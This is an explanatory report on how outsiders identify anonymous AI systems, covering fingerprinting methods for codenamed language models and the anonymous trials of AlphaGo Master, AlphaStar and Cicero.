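For each new answer, n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer to that question before, N is the number of its earlier answers to the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The candidate with the highest score is chosen. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a candidate out. Unusual answers affect the score strongly, since a model that gives "petrichor" where most give "lavender" is likely to give it again.

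| Questions, each asked once | Exact model correct | Family correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

When Parikh tried Bruckner's distance measure on the same data, it identified only 65% of models from forty answers, because one answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution. Parikh also ran a blind trial, querying ten of the models through another company under random code names and recording the guesses before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right when Parikh used all the questions, and eight were right with only the best twenty questions.

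Both methods need dozens or hundreds of short requests to one model, which cost little on OpenRouter but are impractical on Chatbot Arena. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, including OpenAI's o-series, because their first visible word appears only after hidden reasoning.

### Matching token counts

Different tokenizers often split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Services like OpenRouter charge by the token and report the count for every request, so a tester can send the same texts to the anonymous model and to known models and see which counts match. The testers who linked Ox Alpha to Z.ai relied partly on this kind of match.

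A hidden system prompt complicates the comparison because it adds tokens to every request. In Parikh's tests, "What is today's date?" used 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7. But if the hidden text has a fixed length, it adds the same number of tokens to every message, and the tester can cancel it out by comparing how the counts change from one message to the next.

In Parikh's audit of OpenRouter, one company offered a model it described as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the one-word answers looked like those of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Parikh sent three messages, and the token counts were 20, 43 and 24, exactly the same as Gemma 4's. Other companies' copies of Maverick gave 15, 40 and 21. A fixed hidden prompt would have raised all three counts by the same amount, but the differences were 5, 3 and 3. When asked its name, the model also called itself Gemma 4 in two replies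 out of three. The company answered that it was serving Meta's official release, but didn't address the token counts. Counts from three short messages would be weak evidence alone, but they are convincing together with the one-word answers and the model's name for itself. For a tester who has only token counts, longer and more varied texts would make a coincidental match less likely.

Since developers reuse tokenizers, even a perfect match can leave several candidates. Two releases of Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, gave identical token counts. A company that builds on another's open model usually keeps its tokenizer, so the match may point to the company that made the original. If a developer introduces a new tokenizer, no known model will match. The method can't be used on Chatbot Arena, because visitors don't see token counts.

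### Rewriting and filtering the answers

A developer that wants to hide a model's identity can change its answers before users see them. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers of their five chat models, then trained and tested the classifier on each kind of rewrite separately. Its accuracy fell from about 97% to 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. An outsider would probably do worse if they had only ordinary answers from the candidates and did not know how the developer had rewritten the anonymous model's answers.

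Filtering interfered with identification more, at least at first. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an operator who intercepts any answer that mentions a model or its maker, or contains a standard phrase of refusal. Replacing these answers with a fixed sentence cut the accuracy of the eight questions by more than half, and substituting another model's answer cut it further. But testers who switched to other kinds of question did about as well as before. Even thirty ordinary requests, such as asking for a movie recommendation, identified the model about 90% of the time. To prevent this, an operator would have to alter ordinary answers too, but a developer running a public test wants people's reactions to the model's real answers.

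Lighter changes made less difference. In Parikh's experiment with fourteen models, the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving the model a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16. Cho and Kim found that making Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers more random had almost no effect on accuracy, which went from 94.6% to 94.9%. Turning off reasoning can be more misleading. Without it, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 gave one-word answers that Parikh's method attributed to its predecessor, Kimi K2.

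### When the right model is not on the list

Parikh named the exact model 92.5% of the time from forty answers, while Bruckner, using far more answers, got the family right only 59.5% of the time. The main reason is probably that Parikh's models were on the list of known models and Bruckner's were not, though Parikh also used a better scoring method and a different list. A codenamed model is also missing from the list, so identifying one is at least as hard as Bruckner's task. It is harder if the model is a company's first, because every model in Bruckner's family test had at least one relative on the list.

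A closed-set classifier assigns every answer to one of the models it was trained on, even if the right model isn't among them. Sun and colleagues tested this by leaving a model out of the training data and then classifying that model's answers. When they left out Grok, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An outsider who tested Grok as an anonymous model and trusted this classifier would have attributed it to OpenAI with some confidence.

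Training on other models' text may explain part of this. Sun and colleagues trained two models from different companies, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier that could normally tell such models apart 96.5% of the time was then right only 59.8% of the time. A model's wording may therefore reveal whose text it learned from rather than who made it.

The same problem affects attempts to establish lineage, meaning which earlier model a new one was built from. The software company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it. Bruckner found that its one-word answers were as close to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other, and Parikh matched the same two models using different questions. This is good evidence of some connection, but Parikh notes that it doesn't prove that one was built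 from the other. Answers can also fail to show a known relationship. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's, apparently because Nvidia had trained it so heavily afterwards. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) treats lineage as a yes-or-no question about one base model at a time, which at least makes it possible to conclude that a model descends from none of the candidates.

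Open-set methods choose a name and also decide whether the model is on the list at all. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which deals with models inside coding tools, describes the procedure. The program first finds the best match on the list, and then a separate detector decides whether the match is good enough to accept. The researchers train the detector on models deliberately left off the list and test it on others not used in training. Pasquini and colleagues had built a simpler detector. On ten new models, it correctly determined whether a model was on the list 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

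*CAPTA* (2026), which identifies the models behind AI agents, reports better results. The test used 20 listed models and 5 unlisted ones. When set to reject about 5% of listed models by mistake, the method correctly named 94.7% of the listed models and recognised 89.9% of the unlisted ones as unknown. At a 1% setting, it named 98.6% of the listed models but recognised only 79.7% of the unlisted ones. At 10%, it named 89.8% of the listed models and recognised 94.5% of the unlisted ones.

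Even with these high rates, how often the method would be right about a codenamed model depends on how many codenamed models are new. Suppose that 90 out of 100 are new and 10 are already on the list under another name. At the 5% setting, the method would wrongly give a listed name to about 9 of the new models and correctly name about 9 of the others. A name from the method would therefore be right only about half the time, while a verdict of "unknown" would be right more than 99% of the time. In this situation, an open-set method is much better at establishing that a model is new than at naming it, and identifying a new model's maker would depend on whatever family resemblance the other methods can find.

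Outsiders can also save an anonymous model's answers and later check whether a newly released model is the one that gave them. When Pasquini and colleagues added models to their list without retraining the program that compares answers, the program identified those models 81.3% of the time. The same approach could help if a developer never confirmed which model had appeared under a codename, but it can't provide an exact match before the model is released.

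## AlphaGo Master's sixty online games, December 2016 to January 2017

Within a day of its first game, outsiders had good reason to think the Go account Magister, soon renamed Master, belonged to a computer program. Many also guessed the program was a new AlphaGo, but nobody could prove it until DeepMind confirmed it on 4 January 2017.

### Seven days on two servers

The account's first game, on the Korean server Tygem, started at about 7 pm Beijing time on 29 December 2016, according to the log of all sixty games in *AlphaGo*, a page on the website of the Dutch research institute CWI. It played as Magister, which Tygem's Chinese version shortened to Magist. That night it won all ten of its games against Chinese professionals of low or middle rank.

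On 30 December the account returned as Master and faced better players. Park Jung-hwan of South Korea lost on time, Lian Xiao of China lost twice, and then Ke Jie, the world's highest-ranked player, lost twice in a row. Master's next game, another win against Park, began only 26 minutes after the start of its second game against Ke. Master won ten more games on 31 December, including two by half a point, the smallest possible margin, against Park and Mi Yuting.

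Late on 1 January, Master moved to the Chinese server Fox. It played ten games there the next day, beating Gu Li twice and Japan's Iyama Yuta once. Park ranked third in the world and Iyama fifth, according to International Business Times UK's *Google's AI neural network has been secretly beating world's top Go players* (2017). More than 4,000 people watched the Iyama game, pookpooi noted in *Who's playing in Tygem?*, a forum thread that followed the account while it was still winning. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to any human who could beat Master. Ke Jie lost for a third time on 3 January.

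All of these games were very fast. Players had 20 seconds for each move on Tygem and usually 30 on Fox, with almost no time in reserve, and a player who exceeded the limit a third time lost the game. Only the veteran champion Nie Weiping got longer, a minute a move, because of his age.

*Is AlphaGo the Master?* (Dou, 2017), which American Go E-Journal published before Master was confirmed to be AlphaGo, reports that the Chinese news site Sina was broadcasting the games live by 4 January. The first challenger that day, Zhou Junxun of Taiwan, tried "imitation Go", copying each of Master's moves on the opposite side of the board. Master's opening defeated the plan, and Zhou resigned after 118 moves.

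After the 59th win, the account posted in Fox's chat, "I'm Dr. Huang of AlphaGo." Aja Huang was the DeepMind engineer who placed the program's moves. *Mysterious Go 'Master' turns out to be new AlphaGo* (Zhang, 2017) puts the message after the sixtieth game, a win against Gu Li, but the forum thread *Who's playing in Tygem?* (2017) contradicts this. There, pookpooi posted a screenshot of the message 47 minutes before another member, xiayun, translated a post by Ke Jie. Ke named AlphaGo and hoped that Gu Li would play his best "in this final game", so the game was not yet over.

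DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed on Twitter the same day, 4 January 2017, that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. Master had been anonymous for six days.

### Which name, and how many games

Early reports disagree about where the account used each name. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) puts Master on Tygem and Magister on Fox, and counts 41 wins by the end of 2016. CWI's log has both names on Tygem and only Master on Fox, with 30 wins by the end of December and the 41st on the evening of 2 January. On 2 January, pookpooi noted that the Tygem account was Magist on 29 December and Master from the 30th, which supports the log. Dou wrote that Master first appeared on 30 December and won thirty games on its first server, but that total is right only if it includes the ten games played as Magister.

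The number of games depends on whether an interrupted game against Chen Yaoye on 4 January is counted. Master had won 51 games when Chen's computer lost its connection a few moves into the next one, and the server recorded a draw. Kotaku Australia treated this as the 52nd game and the end of the winning streak. *Who's next?* (Gong, 2017) gives 61 games with one draw, and Gizmodo Australia reported 60 wins out of 61. CWI leaves the game out and gives 60–0. Both totals are correct, since Master started 61 games and won all 60 that it finished. A few moves provide almost no evidence of either player's strength, so 60–0 is the better figure for judging it. Chen returned later that day for a full game and lost by a point and a half.

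Some opponents' names are also uncertain, because players used nicknames. The opponent in game 26 is Yun Chanhee in the log but Lee Donghun in a list that a forum member copied from a Chinese discussion board. The two sources match for the games against Ke, Park, Gu and Iyama, which matter most as evidence of Master's strength.

### A program, by the second evening

The first well-founded suspicion that Master was a program arose no later than about 6 pm on 30 December, 23 hours after the first game. Ali Jabarin, a European professional at a tournament in China, had just watched the account beat Park for the second time. On his way to the tournament's draw he met Ke Jie, who kept repeating that it was too strong. Jabarin wrote on Facebook that he did not know whether the account was AlphaGo, but that it was "definitely some strong computer", with twenty wins and no losses against top professionals.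 The post survives as a quotation in *Who's playing in Tygem?* and can be dated because the score and opponent he mentioned match only that evening in the log.

Jabarin gave the account's name, server and record, so anyone could check what he said. Twenty straight wins, including some against the best players alive, were already hard to attribute to a strong unknown human. Master's pace also suggested an AI. HPCwire's *Humans Beware There's a New Alpha Dog on the Go Block* (2017) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Master barely paused to think, and xiayun noted on the forum that it played about ten games a day, between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m.

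A few details suggested that the player was a person. Kotaku Australia reported that Jabarin had received a polite message declining a match, and Gu Li was offering a cash prize for beating the account. The prize had nothing to do with who was playing. The message was better evidence, because a person, Huang, was entering AlphaGo's moves by hand. DeepMind's team disclosed on 20 January that in games 9 and 39 the operator had accidentally played a move that AlphaGo had not chosen. Another forum member, Bonobo, asked whether a human might be playing with a program's help. The results were consistent with that, but they would still have required a program stronger than any professional.

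By 4 January, Dou was calling the view that Master was an AI "essentially universal". Outsiders had therefore correctly identified Master as an AI, and Jabarin had done so with two thirds of the games still to be played.

### Why "a computer" did not mean AlphaGo

Several teams had built, or were building, Go programs at professional level. On 2 January, pookpooi listed DeepZenGo from Japan, Tencent's Fine Art (Jueyi in Chinese), a program called Xing Tian that also played on Fox, and GodMoves, which was rumoured to be from the Taiwanese company Acer. Dou reported that Master had registered from Korea, which suggested a Korean team, and the only candidate pookpooi could think of was Dolbaram. The clue was misleading, since DeepMind is in London.

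Kotaku Australia thought Google was unlikely to be responsible, because it had publicised AlphaGo's earlier matches heavily and already had two accounts reserved on the leading Chinese and Korean servers. Bonobo recalled Huang saying that AlphaGo would play under the name "AlphaGo[Bot]". These were sensible inferences from DeepMind's past behaviour, but a developer testing a program anonymously will avoid the accounts people are watching.

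Rumours that AlphaGo was playing on Tygem had already circulated in February 2016, when members of the same forum discussed the games of an account named "deepmind" in the thread *AlphaGo seems to be on Tygem* (2016).

Much of the evidence that Master was AlphaGo was coincidental. On 29 December the magazine Science News promoted an article with the words "AlphaGo: Now I am the master", and the account changed its name to Master the next day. When someone suggested to Huang that Master was AlphaGo, he replied only "interesting". On Fox, Master's account had a crown beside its name and Xing Tian's did not, which pookpooi took as a possible link to AlphaGo. Fox also gave crowns to human champions, so the crown was at most a sign that the server's staff knew whose account it was.

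The best argument that Master was a new AlphaGo was its strength. Ke Jie had said that Xing Tian was roughly as good as the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and that Master was much better than Xing Tian. DeepZenGo's makers had rated their own program about 500 Elo points below AlphaGo. If the known rivals had at best caught up with the old AlphaGo, a program far stronger than both was most likely a new AlphaGo.

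This reasoning made it likely that Master was AlphaGo, but did not rule out a rival that had improved quickly. AlphaGo had gone from beating the European champion, Fan Hui, to beating Lee Sedol in only five months. The forum's strongest argument also relied on the judgement of Ke Jie, who was not an outsider. In his post on 4 January, he wrote that he had known Master's identity "from the beginning". Nobody reading the argument on 2 January could have known this.

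Master's playing style gave outsiders little help in identifying its maker. They had only thirteen earlier AlphaGo games for comparison: five against Fan Hui, five against Lee Sedol and three that the program had played against itself. DeepMind had also changed the program a great deal since those games. After losing to it in May 2017, Ke called it a "completely different player" from the version that beat Lee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*. The rules could also have misled a careful observer. In Go, White receives extra points to make up for moving second. AlphaGo's public matches had used 7.5 points, while Master played with 6.5, and after the announcement pookpooi was still wondering how it had managed that.

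The Next Web's *Google secretly squared off its AI against leading Go players* (2017) traced the AlphaGo rumour to a Chinese newspaper, Western China Metropolis Daily, but did not date it. The earliest dated argument that others could examine is therefore the one pookpooi made on 2 January, four days after the first game. Dou wrote that by 4 January more and more people believed the rumour, though it was still "hotly debated". Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* also reported that many observers suspected another team. Outsiders had a good guess about who made the system, but no evidence that singled out DeepMind.

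Huang's message did not convince everyone immediately. One forum member wrote "Case closed", but another looked for a statement from DeepMind and found none. Bonobo pointed out that someone from the AlphaGo team might be running a different program. Hassabis's announcement settled the question because people could be sure it came from him.

### How strong it was

Sixty straight wins put Master at least about 516 Elo points ahead of its opponents, but only in fast games. Some professionals thought this limit mattered a great deal. Science and Technology Daily's *“神秘棋手”再次炒热人工智能* (2017), a page of Chinese press reports from the days after the confirmation, quotes Hu Yaoyu's objection that Master had turned down invitations to slow games. Hu added that its opponents had rushed to play it without studying how it thought. Nie Weiping agreed that Master was formidable but thought some players had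 lost out of fear, collapsing after little more than a hundred moves.

Both objections were reasonable. Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo had come in a slow game, and 45 of Master's 60 opponents resigned, some early. Rémi Coulom, a French developer of Go programs, told Nature that fast games do favour computers, but he expected the results to correlate strongly with those of slow tournament games.

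Coulom's view held up in May 2017, when the Master version won all three of its official, full-length games against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. Three wins prove little by themselves, since the 95% lower bound they give on the program's strength is about 95 Elo points below Ke's. But they extend a long record in fast games to slow ones. The half-point margin in the first game doesn't show that Ke came close to winning, because DeepMind had designed AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, and it would readily give up points to make a win safer.

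DeepMind published ratings for four versions of AlphaGo in its paper on AlphaGo Zero, in Nature in October 2017.

| Version | Main results | DeepMind's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60–0 online; beat Ke Jie 3–0, May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

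The ratings come largely from games between DeepMind's own programs, plus the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, which tie the scale to human players. They are consistent with the one result between the top two versions, Zero and Master. Zero's 327-point lead implies a score of about 87%, and it scored 89%.

AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, a clear jump in capability and nearly twice the gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee. Outsiders could see that Master was far better than the best humans, but even someone certain that it was AlphaGo could not have ruled out, from its sixty wins alone, that it was the same version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. That version's four wins in five games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 38% to 96%, by the Wilson interval, and a player who wins 96% of the time will win sixty games in a row about one time in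 twelve.

The moves were better evidence of a jump in strength. After going through several games on 2 January, the forum member JoeS1 thought there was a large gap in skill between the program and the professionals. Ke Jie's comparison with Xing Tian was directly relevant to the old AlphaGo, but he had inside knowledge, so it is less useful as a test of what outsiders could tell.

Lin Shun-shii, a computer scientist at National Taiwan Normal University who had supervised Huang's doctorate, told the BBC's Chinese service after the confirmation that AlphaGo stood above 4,500 points on the Chinese rating list. DeepMind's later figure was 4,858, but the two can't be compared directly because Elo ratings have meaning only relative to other players on the same scale. Lin compared his figure with 2,773 for Gu Li and 2,764 for Ke Jie, which would put AlphaGo over 1,700 points ahead of them. DeepMind's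 ratings put Master nearly 1,200 points ahead of the best human. Lin either overestimated the lead by more than 500 points or combined numbers from two different scales. It is unclear from the page of press reports how he calculated the figure or whether he used the sixty games.

Outsiders could be confident that Master was much stronger than every professional at fast Go, but they could not reliably tell how much stronger, or how much of the lead was new since March 2016.

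### How long DeepMind had it

Hassabis called Master a "new prototype version" of AlphaGo but did not say when it was ready. If DeepMind used its best version against Lee Sedol, in the match that ended on 15 March 2016, it reached Master's strength at some point in the nine and a half months between then and 29 December. Ke Jie had learned the account's identity before the games, so the version existed for at least a short time before the public saw it. DeepMind could therefore have had it internally for anything from days to most of a year.

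## Blind trials against human players: AlphaStar in 2019 and Cicero in 2022

Blizzard announced the AlphaStar trial on 10 July 2019, so StarCraft II players already knew the program was DeepMind's and only had to work out which accounts it used and how well it played. Within 18 days they had found three of the accounts and had a fair idea of their strength. DeepMind then hid the program better, and there is no sign that outsiders identified the accounts used by the final version. In 2022 Meta ran a similar trial with Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and nobody exposed it.

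### Two private matches in December 2018

AI Impacts dates AlphaStar's 5–0 win over Dario "TLO" Wünsch to 12 December 2018 and its 5–0 win over the higher-ranked Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz to 19 December. DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019, so it had kept AlphaStar internal for at least 43 days.

Unusually, the internal period also has a rough upper limit. At a public panel on 3 November 2018, someone asked Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind whether the program could play the audience that day, and he replied that it was still a bit early in the research. If he was being frank, AlphaStar became good enough to beat Wünsch within the next 39 days, and the internal period lasted between 43 and 82 days. That range is much narrower than any available for AlphaGo Master.

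The match conditions favoured the program. According to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), AlphaStar could play only as Protoss against Protoss, on one map, and Wünsch was a Zerg specialist. It could also see all its visible units at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map. DeepMind noted that AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute than either professional, and argued that it had won through better decisions.

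AI Impacts looked at when those actions happened. In each of its wins against Komincz, AlphaStar had a five-second burst of nearly 500 actions per minute or more during combat, without a wasted click. AI Impacts found no human professional who clearly managed that in a fight. Komincz won a live match in January against a version that had to use the camera, though DeepMind had trained that version for only seven days. AlphaStar had beaten professionals in private, but outsiders could reasonably doubt how much of its advantage came from strategy. The ladder trial could test this under stricter limits and against many more opponents.

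### The design of the ladder trial

DeepMind let AlphaStar play as all three races. It gave the system detailed information only about the part of the map within its camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that accompanied the results in October, explains that the game's own counter can record one of these actions as up to three. The cap is therefore 264 actions a minute by DeepMind's count and up to 792 by the game's.

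In practice AlphaStar was slower than that. Vinyals and colleagues report that it averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, depending on the race, compared with 165 to 205 for human players, and that its peaks were well below theirs. It also took about a tenth of a second to act on each observation and waited 0.37 seconds on average before the next one. Wünsch judged the limits fair, but by then he was a member of the team and a co-author of the paper. AI Impacts noted that the limits also protected the experiment, since superhuman speed would have revealed to opponents that they were playing an AI.

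The trial was blind in both directions, since AlphaStar received no information about its opponents either. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the blind design, the trial did not directly test how AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

Most players opted in, and they could change their minds at any time. Blizzard also told them that AlphaStar would not learn from their games. A player in the forum thread *You can now play StarCraft 2 against DeepMind* quoted the opt-in privacy policy, under which DeepMind would receive replays that included the player's skill level, race and time of play. DeepMind would use a version of the game that removed certain identifying details from saved replays, but it warned that players might still be identifiable in some cases and that staff might see full player details during live games.

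Players therefore consented to the experiment as a whole, but not to any particular game. Someone who wanted to know whether each opponent was a machine could only opt out altogether, an option Master's opponents did not have.

### Three versions and their ratings

DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. AlphaStar Supervised had only learned to imitate human games. After the same imitation training, AlphaStar Mid had played other versions of itself for 27 days in what DeepMind called a league, and AlphaStar Final had done so for 44 days. Each stage had a separate program for each of the game's three races, and the nine programs played 360 games in total.

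The figures below come from Vinyals and colleagues, except for Mid's ratings, which a poster listed in the forum thread *AlphaStar paper is out*.

| Version | Games per race | Protoss MMR | Terran MMR | Zerg MMR | Share of players outranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30 | 3,607 | 3,947 | 3,544 | 84% on average |
| Mid | 60 | 6,066 | 5,621 | 5,920 | At least 99.5% |
| Final | 30 | 6,275 | 6,048 | 5,835 | 99.93%, 99.86% and 99.76% |

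The shares are of the roughly 90,000 players active enough for the European server to place them in a league. Final would have ranked about 63rd as Protoss, 126th as Terran and 216th as Zerg. Grandmaster, the top league, has 200 places in each region, so the Zerg program was close to the cutoff.

Ratings rose by about 2,200 points on average from Supervised to Mid, too much for sampling error to explain. The improvement from Mid to Final is much less certain, because thirty games against evenly matched opponents determine a rating only to within about 250 points either way. The Zerg program's 85-point loss and the Protoss program's 209-point gain could easily be chance. The Terran program's 427-point gain is harder to dismiss, but Mid's ratings were still rising when DeepMind stopped testing it, so part of the gain may be because Mid's rating hadn't yet levelled off.

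The results are even less reliable when broken down by opponent. The Final Zerg program was rated 5,531 in ten games against Terran players and 6,500 in six games against other Zerg players. Sixteen games are too few to conclude that it was nearly a thousand points better against Zerg than against Terran.

Press reports gave other figures, most of which describe a different version or use a different average. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, reprinted from Nature's news pages, put AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of players, while the paper's summary puts it above 99.8%. Both figures refer to Final. The first is the average over the three races, and even the Zerg program reaches the second after rounding. The record of 61 wins in 90 games also covers only Final.

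During the trial, Gong (2019) wrote in *Where's AlphaStar?* about accounts that had won 52 or 53 games out of 60, which belonged to AlphaStar Mid. He put them above 95% of players, apparently because they were in Master, the league below Grandmaster, but they were above more than 99.5%. He also wrote that DeepMind had removed all restrictions on the program, when the limits were tighter than in January. The forum poster who listed Mid's ratings gave AlphaStar Final 25 games per race, but DeepMind's paper gives 30.

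### How players found three accounts

Players started looking for AlphaStar as soon as they heard about the trial. Komincz wondered on Twitter whether anybody would be able to detect it (reprinted in Packt Hub, 2019). Many people on Reddit soon claimed to have played it and posted their replays. Gong reported that by 28 July, commenters on a post by a user called iNcontroL had settled on three accounts as AlphaStar's.

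All three accounts had "barcode" names, made up of capital I's and lower-case l's that look almost identical on screen. This was weak evidence by itself, because Kotaku's *Korean StarCraft II Players Sure Know How To Hide Their Identity* had reported that nearly everyone in the Korean top 100 used such a name to stop rivals from studying their tactics. But in *A new Star is born*, a student report from Heidelberg University, Daub (2019) read each capital I as 0 and each lower-case l as 1 and got 31, 32 and 33 in binary. Account 31 played only Protoss, 32 only Terran and 33 only Zerg. Independent players would be very unlikely to choose consecutive numbers by chance.

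According to Scientific American, players also noticed that the three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Human players' counts don't usually match like that, but an experimenter would have good reason to want equal samples for each race. Much of what exposed AlphaStar was DeepMind's good experimental practice of giving each program its own account, labelling the accounts in order and scheduling the same number of games for each.

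The replays then showed that the player was probably not human. Strong StarCraft players assign groups of units to keys, called control groups, to select them instantly. The replays from these accounts showed no control groups, and AI Impacts knew of nobody who played that way at a high level. A Reddit user called uTriple suggested that AlphaStar did use control groups but that they were invisible because it gave its commands through a programming interface. AlphaStar did use such an interface, but Vinyals and colleagues explain that it could select any set of units directly, so it didn't need control groups. Limiting AlphaStar's speed therefore did not remove this difference between its replays and a person's.

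Some games also looked odd during play. AI Impacts describes one by Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games. Near the end, his opponent lifted its buildings off the ground when it had clearly lost, and flew workers into Lowko's base to attack his units. Lowko won, watched the replay and found many more oddities, including the missing control groups. In other replays, the suspected program walled itself into its own base or stuck with a failing tactic. AI Impacts thought it unclear whether anyone had recognised AlphaStar during a match rather than afterwards.

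If opponents realise only afterwards that they were playing an AI, their play in that game is still a fair test. But once the accounts are public, the next opponent may recognise the name, or at least be suspicious of a barcode name. Vinyals and colleagues write that players compromised the anonymity after 50 games and that DeepMind therefore halted the Mid test while the ratings were still rising. The test ended at 60 games per race, so AlphaStar apparently played about ten games with each race after players had found the accounts.

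The players' suspicion arose at most 18 days after the announcement, and it was well-founded, since anyone could check the match histories and replays. DeepMind published its confirmation on 30 October, 94 days after Gong's article, but the delay made little difference to players who already had the account names.

### What DeepMind changed for the final version

For Final, DeepMind removed the clues that had exposed Mid. It used several accounts to run games in parallel and avoid identification, and Scientific American reports that it switched accounts regularly. People could no longer look for three accounts with matching totals, and the 30 games per race left only a short record on each account.

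DeepMind also changed the accounts' starting ratings. Supervised and Mid had begun without a rating, like any new player, so Mid first faced many weaker opponents. Its three accounts won 158 of 180 games, or 88%, by Gong's count, and a new account that wins nearly nine games in ten attracts attention. DeepMind started Final's accounts at ratings drawn at random from the range it had estimated for Mid, so they met strong opponents immediately. Final won 68% of its games, so the win rates alone, without the opponents' ratings, would wrongly suggest that AlphaStar had got worse.

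Each account's ladder rating was a poor measure of the program's skill, because it depended heavily on the artificial rating at which DeepMind had started the account, and there were too few games to correct that. DeepMind instead estimated the program's skill from its opponents' ratings. An outsider who found one of the accounts could have used the same method, but only on the games that account had played.

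No outsider seems to have identified any of Final's accounts before the paper came out. AI Impacts, writing on 17 September, mentioned dozens of replays from players who believed they had met AlphaStar, but the account records it discussed were from the early accounts, and those pages no longer showed any results. Daub listed only the three Mid accounts and believed that AlphaStar had stopped playing. His report is dated 24 October, but its declaration of authorship is dated 8 August, so he may have written that before Final's games. Nature received the paper on 30 August. If that draft already contained Final's results, the games were over by then, and players looking for AlphaStar in September could no longer have met it.

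Some of Final's opponents may still have recognised it from a replay, because it selected units in the same way as Mid and the missing control groups would have been just as visible. But they would have had to connect their game with other people's, and AlphaStar played only a tiny fraction of the games on the ladder. A poster in *AlphaStar paper is out* said the ladder had tens of thousands of games a day and argued that nobody would bother to prepare for such a rare opponent.

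### What the ratings told outsiders

People who had found the Mid accounts could judge their strength quite well. In September, AI Impacts used videos, replays and a Reddit post about the accounts' ratings to estimate that AlphaStar was winning most of its games against grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with Wünsch. It was right about Wünsch, whose rating was about 6,336. By Blizzard's formula, the three Mid programs would have won between 10% and 32% of their games against him, and even Final's Protoss program, the best of the nine, would have won about 46%.

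The first part is more doubtful. Mid's Protoss and Zerg programs had ratings high enough for the top 200, but its Terran program did not, and a player near the bottom of Grandmaster should lose to most of the others in it. Sources from the time also disagree about the accounts' league. Gong and Daub put them in Master league, while AI Impacts wrote that they had reached Grandmaster. Both could be true of different accounts or dates. These doubts are small compared with the uncertainty about how far the Go program Master was ahead of its opponents, because the StarCraft ladder gave outsiders a rating for AlphaStar and for everyone it played.

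Knowing who had made the program could make it harder to judge its strength. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) recalled expecting AlphaStar to beat everyone in the blind games. He had reasoned that DeepMind usually announces something only when it is very confident of the result, so the program must already be superhuman. He later concluded that DeepMind had announced the trial partly for legal reasons, and that the announcement showed only that DeepMind thought the test worth running. A player who looked only at the ratings, without knowing who owned the accounts, would have made a better estimate.

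DeepMind's own earlier figures would also have misled an outsider. In January, DeepMind rated the camera version of AlphaStar above 7,000 MMR on its internal leaderboard, but AlphaStar Final's ratings on the real ladder averaged 6,053. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the January program played one race on one map under looser speed limits, and an internal rating comes mostly from games against other versions of the program. Still, the difference of nearly a thousand points is a good argument for testing against the public.

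Neither the ratings nor the paper showed how AlphaStar would do once people had studied it. Dave Churchill, a researcher on StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Daub had noticed the same weakness in the Mid replays, in which AlphaStar struggled against flying units and surprise attacks. A poster in *AlphaStar paper is out* called Final's ratings a high-water mark that would drop quickly once opponents knew what they were playing. That is plausible, but nobody could test it, because DeepMind never gave players a named account to practise against during the trial.

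### Cicero's forty games of Diplomacy

Meta's trial of Cicero was closer to an anonymous public test, because opponents did not know that a new program had joined their games. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players make and break alliances in private conversation, then reveal their moves simultaneously, so a program has to negotiate convincingly as well as choose good moves. Meta's Diplomacy team described the trial in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Science, November 2022).

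Cicero played 40 games on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022, in a league with five-minute rounds of negotiation. It played against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, which the paper compares with 12.4% for its opponents. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and every point Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. A player as good as the rest would average one seventh, or 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. It was clearly a strong player, but strong human players get similar results, so its scores gave nobody a reason to suspect a machine.

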